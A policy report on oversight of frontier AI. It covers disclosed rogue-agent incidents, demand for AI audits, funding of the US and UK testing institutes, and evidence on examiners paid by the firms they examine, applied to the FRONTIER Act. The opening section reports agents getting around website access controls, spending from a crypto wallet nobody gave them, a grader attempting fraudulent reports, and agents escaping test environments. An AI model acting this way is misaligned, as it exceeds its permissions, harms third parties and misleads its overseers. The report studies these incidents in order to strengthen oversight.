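*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counts 19 incidents of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had published by mid-October. Most took place in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later. In one, an internal model looking for research data got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed records. Its written reasoning included repeated questions about whether this was ethical. A second model, which OpenAI used to grade the work, did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some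 responses correct.

A grader like that can make the problem worse, because training strengthens whatever behaviour gets a good mark. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has suggested that earlier rewards for undetected cheating may explain the Hugging Face attack. On 6 October, another of OpenAI's automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings. OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and now monitors all of that activity for misbehaviour.

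Testing before release could not have caught most of this trouble, because it came earlier. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, shortly before the model's release. On the same day, in OpenAI's own testing, a model from that family spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. METR could not have known, because OpenAI did not notice until September.

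Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, who had no contract with OpenAI, found one of the largest episodes of misaligned activity by its agents. They traced about 17,000 posts by the agents on an abandoned German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such cases, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). By 26 September it had warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Any cost to those organisations was an externality of OpenAI's work.

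OpenAI now publishes unflattering reports that other developers can learn from. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first batch released under the company's new rules. But OpenAI chose those rules and can change them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not have covered these incidents.

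The 19 cases also don't show that OpenAI is more careless than its rivals. Anthropic and Meta have reported agents escaping from test environments too. UK AISI separately recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its own hacking tests, including attempts to create fake identities online, and only two involved an OpenAI model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Most of the others came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. Of the 24 incidents that METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Such counts depend heavily on who looks and who publishes. A company that expects the public to read a long list as a bad record has a reason to keep its list short.

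### What buyers, insurers and investors ask for

Business customers already require software suppliers to prove that their ordinary security is sound. Suppliers hire an accounting or certification firm to examine them against a standard such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, then show customers the result. Brundage and colleagues describe this market as mature, and some leading AI developers take part in it. But customers have no equally established certificate to ask for when they want to know whether a developer protects its model weights or whether outsiders can manipulate its models. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the frontier AI they buy, especially for health and defence, which would create some of the missing demand.

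The wider market for checking AI products is much larger than frontier testing, which has a few hundred specialists. In 2024 the British government's technology department estimated that 524 firms sold AI assurance in the UK, employed more than 12,000 people and added about £1 billion a year to the economy. Only 84 specialised in AI assurance. Much of this work helps businesses check their own uses of AI, for example by testing whether a recruitment tool is biased.

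Some insurers are moving to exclude AI risks, while others are starting to cover them. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for harm from generative AI that took effect in January 2026. An insurer that uses these exclusions has no reason to examine anyone's models. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, has proposed a standard that would let insurers offer better terms to businesses that use audited models.

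This insurance gives businesses a reason to test the tools they use, and it may eventually give developers better information. It mostly covers the everyday failures that theory suggests markets handle best. Insurers also need data on how often accidents happen and what they cost, which they lack for rare disasters. Brundage and colleagues think audits could supply some of this data, but insurers can hardly demand audits that few firms can perform.

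Investors are in a stronger position, because frontier developers need enormous amounts of capital. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing in 2026 to sell shares to the public. Securities law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts and disclose material risks, but not to have their models audited. Shareholders might ask for a model audit anyway, since a scandal could cost them a lot. But limited liability weakens their incentive to guard against the largest disasters.

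### Is the market just young?

A defender of private provision could reply that frontier AI is only a few years old and that assurance takes time to develop. There is evidence for this. METR went from reviewing one company's risk report in 2025 to examining the internal models of four companies in early 2026. Evaluators set up a forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards. The British government estimated that the UK assurance market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035, more than six times its size in 2024.

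However, growth in the British market would not necessarily bring more scrutiny of frontier developers, because its customers mostly pay to have their own products checked. The deepest examinations of those developers have depended on donations and voluntary access. No customer bought METR's report on the four companies, and any of the four could decline to take part in the next one. More demand for assurance would increase scrutiny of frontier developers only if buyers insisted on internal access to them.

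The speed of adoption also matters. If level 2 audits took ten years to spread, as security certificates might in an ordinary industry, many generations of models would be released and replaced first. Agents broke into Hugging Face less than two months after METR published its warning about rogue deployments.

Some older industries developed safety certification through the market, while others relied on legislation. Manufacturers paid Underwriters Laboratories to test and certify consumer products because people avoided goods without a trusted mark. Drug makers had plenty of customers before 1937, but the United States made approval before sale compulsory only after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people that year. In aviation, industry leaders supported the 1926 federal law that introduced some compulsory certification, because they believed aeroplanes would not reach their commercial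 potential without it.

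## Are public institutions equipped to evaluate and secure AI?

Mandatory AI checks require government staff who can carry them out, or at least judge a private examiner's work. Members of Congress from both parties and OpenAI have backed a larger federal testing centre. Public bodies' funding can be judged against the tasks their governments have assigned them, the budgets of similar bodies abroad, and the size of the industry they examine. The American centre looks badly underfunded on all three measures, and the British one mainly on the last. But some of the problems public bodies had with AI in 2026 would have occurred whatever their budgets.

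### What Congress has provided

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in 2026. The centre also had a $10 million loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from a federal fund for modernising government technology, so IFP put its working budget at about $15 million a year. Other parts of NIST also work on AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in a joint letter with other organisations that NIST received $55 million for AI in 2026, including CAISI's share (ARI, 2026). The United States therefore spends several times CAISI's budget on AI measurement, although CAISI is the part of NIST responsible for testing frontier models.

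For 2027, the president requested $27 million for the centre, an $11 million base plus a $16 million increase. According to NIST's request to Congress, the increase would pay for 34 new posts, including five evaluation scientists and two specialists in attacking computer systems. NIST also set a target of eight published test reports on frontier models in 2027 with the extra money and four without it, rising to twelve and five by 2029. The increase works out at $4 million for each extra report in 2027, but this overstates the cost of a report because the new staff would also do other research.

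The House Science Committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The authorisation would permit this spending, but Congress would have to provide the money through a separate appropriation. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed.

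Congress had not settled the 2027 figure by early December 2026, two months into the budget year. A stopgap law funded the government until 11 December, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend it to 19 March 2027. Stopgap laws usually hold agencies close to the previous year's spending, so the centre may wait almost half the budget year for any increase.

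AI moves much faster than this budget process. IFP notes that officials prepared the 2027 request before the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a large jump in hacking ability. Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) shows that by June, NIST's budget officials were already turning to the request for fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027. They have to guess what testers will need for models that nobody has trained yet.

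The centre is also part of a shrinking agency. A House spending bill would cut NIST's laboratory funding by 14%, from $843.9 million to $725.4 million. IFP suggests that NIST's leaders could move money to CAISI from other programmes, but that will be harder if those programmes are losing staff. The White House had already requested cuts of 32% to NIST's quantum research and 35% to its biotechnology work.

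The American government does have money for AI. In July 2026 it pledged $5 billion to increase the use of AI in government-backed science (Kovac, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026), which is 500 times the testing centre's appropriation for the year.

### What the assigned work would cost

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI many tasks. IFP sorted them into four groups and estimated that doing all of them would cost $84 million a year, while a reduced version would cost $26 million.

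IFP estimated a cost of about $350,000 a person. It started with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs, based on NIST's own accounts. Dividing each group's budget by the cost per person gives the staffing IFP had in mind: about 70 people to develop tests and standards ($24.6 million), 39 to run tests and follow the progress of AI ($13.7 million), 29 to share findings and work with industry ($10.2 million), and 10 to bring expert advice into government ($3.5 million). The total is roughly 149 people and $52 million.

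IFP then added one leader or support worker for every six to ten technical staff, or 15 to 25 more people. It added 10% for overheads, then 10% of that total for outside contracts and 8% of it for computing. This gives $74 million to $79 million. To reach the full $84 million, the centre would need about 36 leaders and support workers, so IFP seems to have budgeted for somewhat more of them than its stated ratios imply.

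On these assumptions, each employee costs about $454,000 a year, including contracts and computing. NIST's request is similar, at $472,000 for each new post. The table uses IFP's figure to convert each budget into a number of staff.

| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Staff it would support |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | The same, with a year's share of the loan | 33 |
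| $20 million | House committee's bill | 44 |
| $26 million | IFP's reduced version | 57 |
| $27 million | President's request for 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's full version | 185 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 220 |

The cost of each person is fairly well established, but the number of people needed is a matter of judgement. IFP estimated it by talking to members of leading evaluation organisations and comparing its estimates with staffing at bodies such as UK AISI. People who build evaluations probably know best how long the work takes, but they may also think more of it is needed than an outsider would, and some of their employers could win the contracts in the budget. IFP is also campaigning for the larger appropriation.

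Some of the assumptions probably make the estimate too high. The multiplier of 1.8 already includes NIST's running costs, so the 10% added later for overheads may count some of them twice. IFP also applied one salary to everybody, including administrators who would earn less.

Other assumptions make IFP's estimate too low. IFP assumed that tests, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates", and that engineers could then move to other work. Esposito and Zhang's account of how quickly benchmarks stop being useful suggests otherwise. The computing budget, at under $6 million, is small for a centre meant to test every important model repeatedly. Tripling it would raise the total to about $95 million. Senior researchers also cost more than IFP's standard salary, and an average cost per employee of $500,000 instead of $350,000 would raise the total further, to $120 million.

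None of these changes would bring the cost of the full list of jobs close to $10 million. IFP thinks that with about 57 people, the centre could run basic tests for biological, chemical and hacking risks and check foreign models for propaganda and hidden flaws. It would have little capacity to help set up a planned system for banks and utilities to warn each other of AI-enabled attacks, and none to work AI into industry's standards for responding to incidents. The 2026 appropriation would support fewer than half as many people. The centre therefore has far too little money for its assigned tasks, though nobody knows whether it needs $60 million or $120 million.

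### Britain and other countries

UK AISI receives far more. DSIT (2025), the British government's technology department, planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, a 9% cut before inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year, the final £60 million will be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices, 16% less than the 2025/26 budget. DSIT's total research budget will grow faster than inflation over the same period. DSIT says the institute's funding is enough to maintain current operations, so ministers are not planning for its workload to grow, even though models are becoming more capable and harder to test.

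British officials know roughly how much funding they will have for four years, though DSIT says it may move money between programmes and years. Their American counterparts wait each winter for Congress to decide their funding.

UK AISI's funding has paid for a staff that includes more than 100 technical specialists, while NIST's whole AI programme had 93 posts of all kinds in 2026. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models. It also released Inspect, a free program for running evaluations. Researchers and companies elsewhere use Inspect, so it is a public good paid for by one country's taxpayers. It is harder to say how much harm this work has prevented. Developers have fixed weaknesses that British and American testers found, but the developers might have found some of these anyway.

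The other public institutes are mostly small, and their figures don't cover the same things.

| Body | Resources | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | Up to $10 million in 2026, plus a $10 million loan over two years | The centre only |
| UK AISI | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year | The whole institute, including research |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff | Lawyers, economists and policy staff as well as technical experts |
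| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | The institute's initial budget |
| Singapore's institute | S$50 million over five years | The university centre that later became the institute |
| Australia's institute | A$29.9 million | Setting up the institute |
| Japan's institute | A few dozen staff | Includes staff lent by other public bodies |

Canada and Singapore have each committed the equivalent of roughly 7 or 8 million US dollars a year, not far below CAISI's appropriation. Neither country is home to developers on the scale of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The EU AI Office has more people, but only one of its units specialises in the safety of general-purpose models. The office also promotes European AI, writes guidance for companies and, unlike the other bodies in the table, must enforce a law.

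The absolute gap between British and American spending on AI testing, about eight to one, is a more useful guide to what the centre needs than a comparison of budget shares. IFP calculated that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave AI testing the same share of government spending as Britain does. That figure is a poor guide because testing a model costs about the same whatever the size of the tester's government or the population the results protect. A large country therefore gets more from each test.

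If British testers publish a good test of AI models' hacking ability, American and Japanese testers can use it too, so each government has some reason to wait for another to pay. But governments also want tests that draw on their own secrets, and they can't easily share those tests.

### The size of the industry

Developers spend on a far larger scale. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in February 2026 that it expected capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion that year, much of it on data centres and their equipment. At that rate, Alphabet would spend the equivalent of CAISI's annual appropriation about every half hour.

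The comparison with Alphabet's spending doesn't show how much a public tester needs, because a tester doesn't have to build a model to examine it and much of that spending serves ordinary customers. The price of audits is a better guide. On the estimates by Brundage and colleagues, $10 million would buy between 17 and 33 audits at their lowest level, enough to cover many of a year's frontier releases if the centre did nothing else. Continuous examination of five developers at the higher levels would cost more than the whole appropriation, leaving no money for the centre's work on standards and Chinese models.

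Even private evaluators, CAISI's closest rivals for staff, have raised more than its annual appropriation. Epoch AI received a grant of more than twice that amount in October 2026, and Irregular raised eight times that amount from investors.

### Pay, hiring, computers and secure rooms

Most of the technical posts in the 2027 request pay either $143,913 or $169,279 a year. This is less than IFP assumed, and IFP thinks senior researchers and team leaders would need more than the top of the ordinary federal scale. NIST can use special hiring powers to pay some people more. UK AISI has advertised technical posts at between £65,000 and £145,000. Barnes found it hard to compete with the AI companies for staff even at METR, which doesn't have to follow a government pay scale.

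Public bodies can offer things other than pay, such as early access to unreleased models and a chance to influence policy. People who believe in the work will accept lower pay for a few years. The centre then has to replace them, and their knowledge is also useful to their next employer, which may well be a developer.

Hiring takes time even when funding is available. NIST's budget staff assumed that the 34 new posts would provide only 25 person-years of work in 2027, because they would be vacant for a quarter of the time. The House bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could employ. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too, because he could not say what the right number was.

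Salaries and benefits make up only $5.1 million of the $16.1 million increase in the request. Most of the rest would go to contracts, equipment, utilities and similar costs. Computing matters more than it once did because a model's performance depends increasingly on the tools and instructions testers give it. Finding the most effective setup can take many attempts, and a tester who stops early may report that a model lacks an ability that an attacker later brings out. Evaluators then have to read the output, and IFP describes them going through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem properly, guessed, or failed because the question was faulty.

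Public testers can run many evaluations on the developer's own servers, which saves them the cost of hardware. But the developer may then be able to see the questions, which is a serious drawback when the questions draw on classified knowledge of weapons. Running the model on government machines avoids that problem, but the government then has to protect the model's weights from theft. Either way, some staff need security clearances and secure rooms. IFP expects the departments of energy and homeland security to help develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which is cheaper than duplicating their laboratories as long as those departments can spare the staff.

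### Who could examine Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company held back a general release. Governments wanted to know quickly what it could do, but some were much better placed than others to find out.

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview and published its results that month. The model was the first to finish the institute's 32-step simulation of an attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. This is probably the best single example of what the British budget has bought. The institute had already built the simulation and kept scores for earlier models, so it could tell the public how much had changed.

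Axios reported at the time that, in the United States, CAISI and the National Security Agency had access to the model. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids, hospitals and other critical services from attack, did not. According to IFP, CISA still did not have access weeks after the model's release. The White House hurriedly set up a taskforce of several agencies, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called the heads of banks to a meeting. The European Commission was still in talks with Anthropic about access in May.

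CISA lost about 1,000 people in 2025, close to a third of its staff. The administration proposed cutting its budget by $495 million in 2026 and by $707 million in 2027. Even the smaller cut is about 33 times CAISI's working budget. More funding for AI testing would do little for national security if CISA shrank this much at the same time, because testers can discover that a model finds flaws in hospital software, but someone else has to warn the hospitals and help them fix it.

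Access to the model didn't depend on the size of an institution's budget. CAISI could test the model on a tiny budget, while CISA, with a budget of billions, had no access. The European Commission had lawyers, technical staff and a law, although its main enforcement powers over these models did not begin until August. CAISI and UK AISI both had an existing relationship with Anthropic. Money helps to build such a relationship, because a developer gains more from showing its model to testers who find things its own staff missed, but the developer still decides who gets access.

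### Leaders, publication and independence

CAISI had three heads in 2026. The administration hired a director in April and fired that person within days, according to an Associated Press account carried by ABC News in November. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has run the centre since then alongside his main job. Recruitment and long projects, such as building a suite of tests, suffer when priorities may change with each new director.

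The centre also stopped publishing. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described reports that the administration had told it to stop releasing findings about the abilities of leading models. Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August. The halt seems inconsistent with the 2027 request, whose only performance target for the extra $16 million is a number of published reports.

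A detailed account of how a model breaks into networks may help criminals, and published rankings of capability could make developers race harder, as they do in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. These risks are reasons to leave out some details or delay a report, as other testers routinely do, but stopping publication entirely does much more harm. Security agencies can still use the findings, but insurers, business customers, foreign institutes and private evaluators, for whom a published test is a public good, can't. Voters also can't see what their money has paid for. The administration has been similarly reluctant to disclose its rules for testing, and declined to hand over key documents on its voluntary framework after agreeing to a settlement with a non-profit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

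Critics of the campaign for larger budgets can cite all of these problems. An extra $70 million would not have given CISA access to Mythos Preview, kept a director in post or persuaded the White House to let the centre publish. It could make matters worse if a bigger and better-known centre gave credibility to findings that officials had softened. This worry is more pressing now that senior CAISSI staff are to report to the White House.

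The criticism is right about the order of importance in some cases, but it doesn't show that the present budget is adequate. Access is of little use to a centre with two dozen people, because they can't examine several new models a month while also writing standards, studying Chinese systems and advising other agencies. UK AISI had money, staff and access when Mythos Preview appeared, and it produced the result that was widely quoted. Poor funding can also weaken independence. A centre that can't afford to run its own tests has to rely on what developers tell it, and one that must plead for its funding every year has good reason not to annoy the officials who write the budget request.

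An increase to about $26 million therefore looks worthwhile on almost any view, because it would pay for basic tests that the security agencies need even if nobody else sees the results. The case for $84 million is weaker while the centre has no permanent director and can't publish, since much of the larger sum would go on standards and sharing findings with industry. Congress could attach conditions, such as publishing at least a summary of each test. Writing the centre into law, as the House committee's bill would, might also stop each new Commerce Secretary from reorganising it, and would cost almost nothing.

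## What happens when a company pays its own examiner?

AI developers mostly choose which outsiders examine their models. A bill before Congress would require the largest developers to have outside examinations but still let them choose the examiner. Economists who study similar arrangements in other industries usually find that examiners go easy on whoever hires them. But the size of this bias varies widely, and in one large experiment, a different way of hiring examiners removed most of it.

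When a company pays its own examiner, people tend to treat several decisions as one: who chooses the examiner, who pays the fee, who decides how to calculate it, who checks the examiner's work and who receives the report.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court ruled in 1996 that factories likely to pollute heavily must have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

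Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. They randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and moved them to a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900) an audit. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

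The other plants kept hiring their own auditors, and near the end of the experiment the colleges repeated readings at a sample of these plants too. For particles in chimney smoke, the plants' auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. The auditors also reported 73% of readings in a narrow band just under the limit, where the colleges found 19%. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

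Under the new system, that share fell to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so a few unusually dishonest firms can't explain the old results.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary). A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because honest reports led plants to pollute less only where they feared a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where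 a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit.

Duflo and colleagues estimate, very tentatively, that the new system cost $1,300 a plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that two years may be too short to tell whether auditors would eventually collude with the people who check them.

### Customers who can go elsewhere

New York State has private garages test cars' emissions, and it fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. A garage therefore can't win customers by charging less, but drivers can choose a garage they expect to pass their cars. The test earns the garage little compared with the repair work a loyal customer brings, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year. Failing a car makes its owner 11% less likely to come back the next year.

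*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, each nearby rival led the garage to pass about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. Newly opened garages, which had few regular customers, became the most lenient in response to competition.

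Competition is the most likely reason that garages with more neighbours were more lenient. This was not an experiment, so garages on crowded streets might differ in other ways. But 442 of the garages tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. Competition still explains only a small part of the cheating. Earlier studies of California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed.

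The state could revoke any garage's licence. In 2010 its officials carried out nearly 7,000 checks, some of them undercover, and revoked 66 licences, well under 1% of the total.

### Bond ratings and factory audits

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) once earned their money from investors, who wanted accurate ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose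 issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

Higher ratings can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same change and reports that agencies paid by issuers became better and quicker at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors. The likely reason is that a company tells more to an agency it has a contract with. Both findings can be true, since an examiner can know more and still favour the client. AI evaluators face the same trade-off, because developers control most of the information about a model before its release.

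An examiner paid by someone other than the company can have a different bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which raters paid by investors favoured ratings that suited the investor's position, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduced the effect. An insurer or a large shareholder that paid for an AI audit would also have a financial stake in the result.

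Clothing and electronics brands pay for inspections of their suppliers' factories, or make the suppliers pay. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, analysed 16,795 of these audits, which looked for problems such as child labour, illegal hours and blocked fire exits. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid. The study compared audits of the same factory, so differences between good and bad factories don't explain this result. The brand usually decided who would pay, and the researchers' interviews gave no sign that it based the decision on the factory's record.

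*The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, by Short and Toffel, reviews many studies of this kind and concludes that examiners are also more lenient when they have a long relationship with a client or hope to sell it other services.

### Which decisions matter most

Who chooses the examiner seems to matter at least as much as who pays. New York fixed the fee for car tests, so garages could not earn more from a test by passing the car. They were still lenient, because customers could go elsewhere. A rule that stops clients from paying more for good results would not have solved this problem.

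Duflo and colleagues could not test the parts of their package separately, but they explain why each part probably depends on the others. If plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor profits from a reputation for leniency even if somebody occasionally checks its work. If nobody checks, a plant can bribe the auditor it has been assigned. The fee also has to cover the cost of the work. Before the reform, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for audits that often would have cost about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

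The evidence on accuracy bonuses and repeat checks is weaker. The pollution levels that auditors reported in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, but every auditor in that system became eligible at the same time, so another change may have contributed to the rise. Audit firms that had recently had a reading rechecked also became more accurate at plants outside the new system, apparently because they realised that those readings might be checked too.

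None of these studies tested whether it matters who sees the report first. It plausibly does, because a company that sees a critical report before anyone else can press the examiner to soften it. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

### Licensed private examiners for AI

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. A government would decide the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators that showed they could achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete on price and method. Officials would supervise the private regulators instead of examining every model themselves. McAllister made a similar case for other industries in *Regulation by Third-Party Verification*, arguing that agencies lack the resources to detect rule-breaking.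 The US government's AI testing centre has the same lack of resources.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would bring a version of this idea into American law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of early September.

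The proposed *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require two different examinations. One is a yearly audit of any frontier developer with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over three years. An outside auditor would check whether the company follows its own published safety framework. Neither the auditor nor the company could have a financial interest in the other, and the company could not make the fee depend on the findings. After receiving the report, the company would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the government.

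The other examination would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the company's safety framework is good enough, which is harder than checking whether the company follows it. The examination would also cover models used only inside the company, which were involved in most of OpenAI's trouble in 2026.

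The IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If it learned that an earlier reassurance no longer held, it would have seven days to say so. If it found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend work on the model. Developers would have to give the IVO access to records, systems and staff on request. That access could provide much of the kind of private information that bond raters got by working for issuers, without making the IVO depend on the developer's goodwill. However, staff who must answer questions may still volunteer little.

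To get a licence, an organisation would have to explain its methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Commerce Department would write detailed rules on conflicts of interest and funding disclosure within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The department would have to revoke a licence if the IVO's methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. In the second case, the IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

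The duty to hire an IVO would begin at least a year after the department licensed one that could take on a client, so it would never begin if no suitable organisation applied for a licence.

### How the bill compares with the Gujarat reform

| Decision | Gujarat reform | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner? | Researchers, at random | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
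| Who pays? | A central fund | The developer | Not stated, but presumably the developer, which hires the IVO |
| How is the fee set? | Flat rate, later with a bonus for accuracy | By negotiation, but not tied to results | No rule in the bill |
| Who re-checks the work? | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Nobody routinely | The government can order a repeat at any time |
| Who gets the report first? | The plant and the regulator both receive it | The developer | Government and developer together |

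The IVO assessment handles the delivery of reports well, and its rules on access are much stronger than anything evaluators have now. Its rules on re-checking are weaker than Gujarat's because the government may order a repeat but doesn't have to. Auditors have less to fear if they know that officials rarely order one.

The bill is weakest on who chooses the IVO. Its section on IVOs doesn't stop a developer from replacing a critical IVO with a friendlier one, or limit how long the two can work together. The ban on tying fees to results covers only the yearly audit. The Commerce Department could probably extend the ban to IVOs through its conflict-of-interest rules, but the example of the New York garages suggests that the hope of keeping a client would still influence IVOs.

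IVOs would also have broad protection from lawsuits. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury that it caused by wilful misconduct. Some protection makes sense, because a small firm might refuse the work if one claim could ruin it. But with this much protection, a merely careless IVO would have little to lose except its licence and reputation.

### The case for letting developers choose

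Supporters expect licensing to be enough of a safeguard. Fathom, a group that supports independent verification of AI, praises the bill for licensing competing organisations that can improve their methods, instead of writing one testing method into law. The government can revoke the licence of any organisation whose work "does not hold up in the field". Private examiners can also hire faster and pay more than a public agency, which matters when the federal testing centre struggles to match private salaries and benchmarks stop being useful within months. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, gives the sponsors' argument that one national standard is better for developers than a different one in each state.

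The points about speed and expertise are strong, but the point about licences is weaker because Gujarat's auditors could lose theirs too. The regulator there had no good way to tell which auditors were lying until somebody repeated the measurements. Officials may also hesitate to revoke an IVO's licence if only two or three organisations can do the work, since its clients would then have nobody to examine them.

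Competition among examiners can improve their methods, but it can also reward leniency, depending on whom they are trying to please. Examiners can compete for a government's approval instead of a developer's. More auditors volunteered for the reformed system in Gujarat than it could use, even though plants had no say in who got the work.

### Few clients and no agreed measure

The pressure to please a client could be greater in AI than in any of these industries. A Gujarat audit team could take up to 15 plants a year, so a team at that limit would lose about 7% of its work if one client left, while an IVO with three clients would lose a third. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in concentrated markets can have more reason to protect their reputations, but that American experience suggests this isn't enough without a regulator watching.

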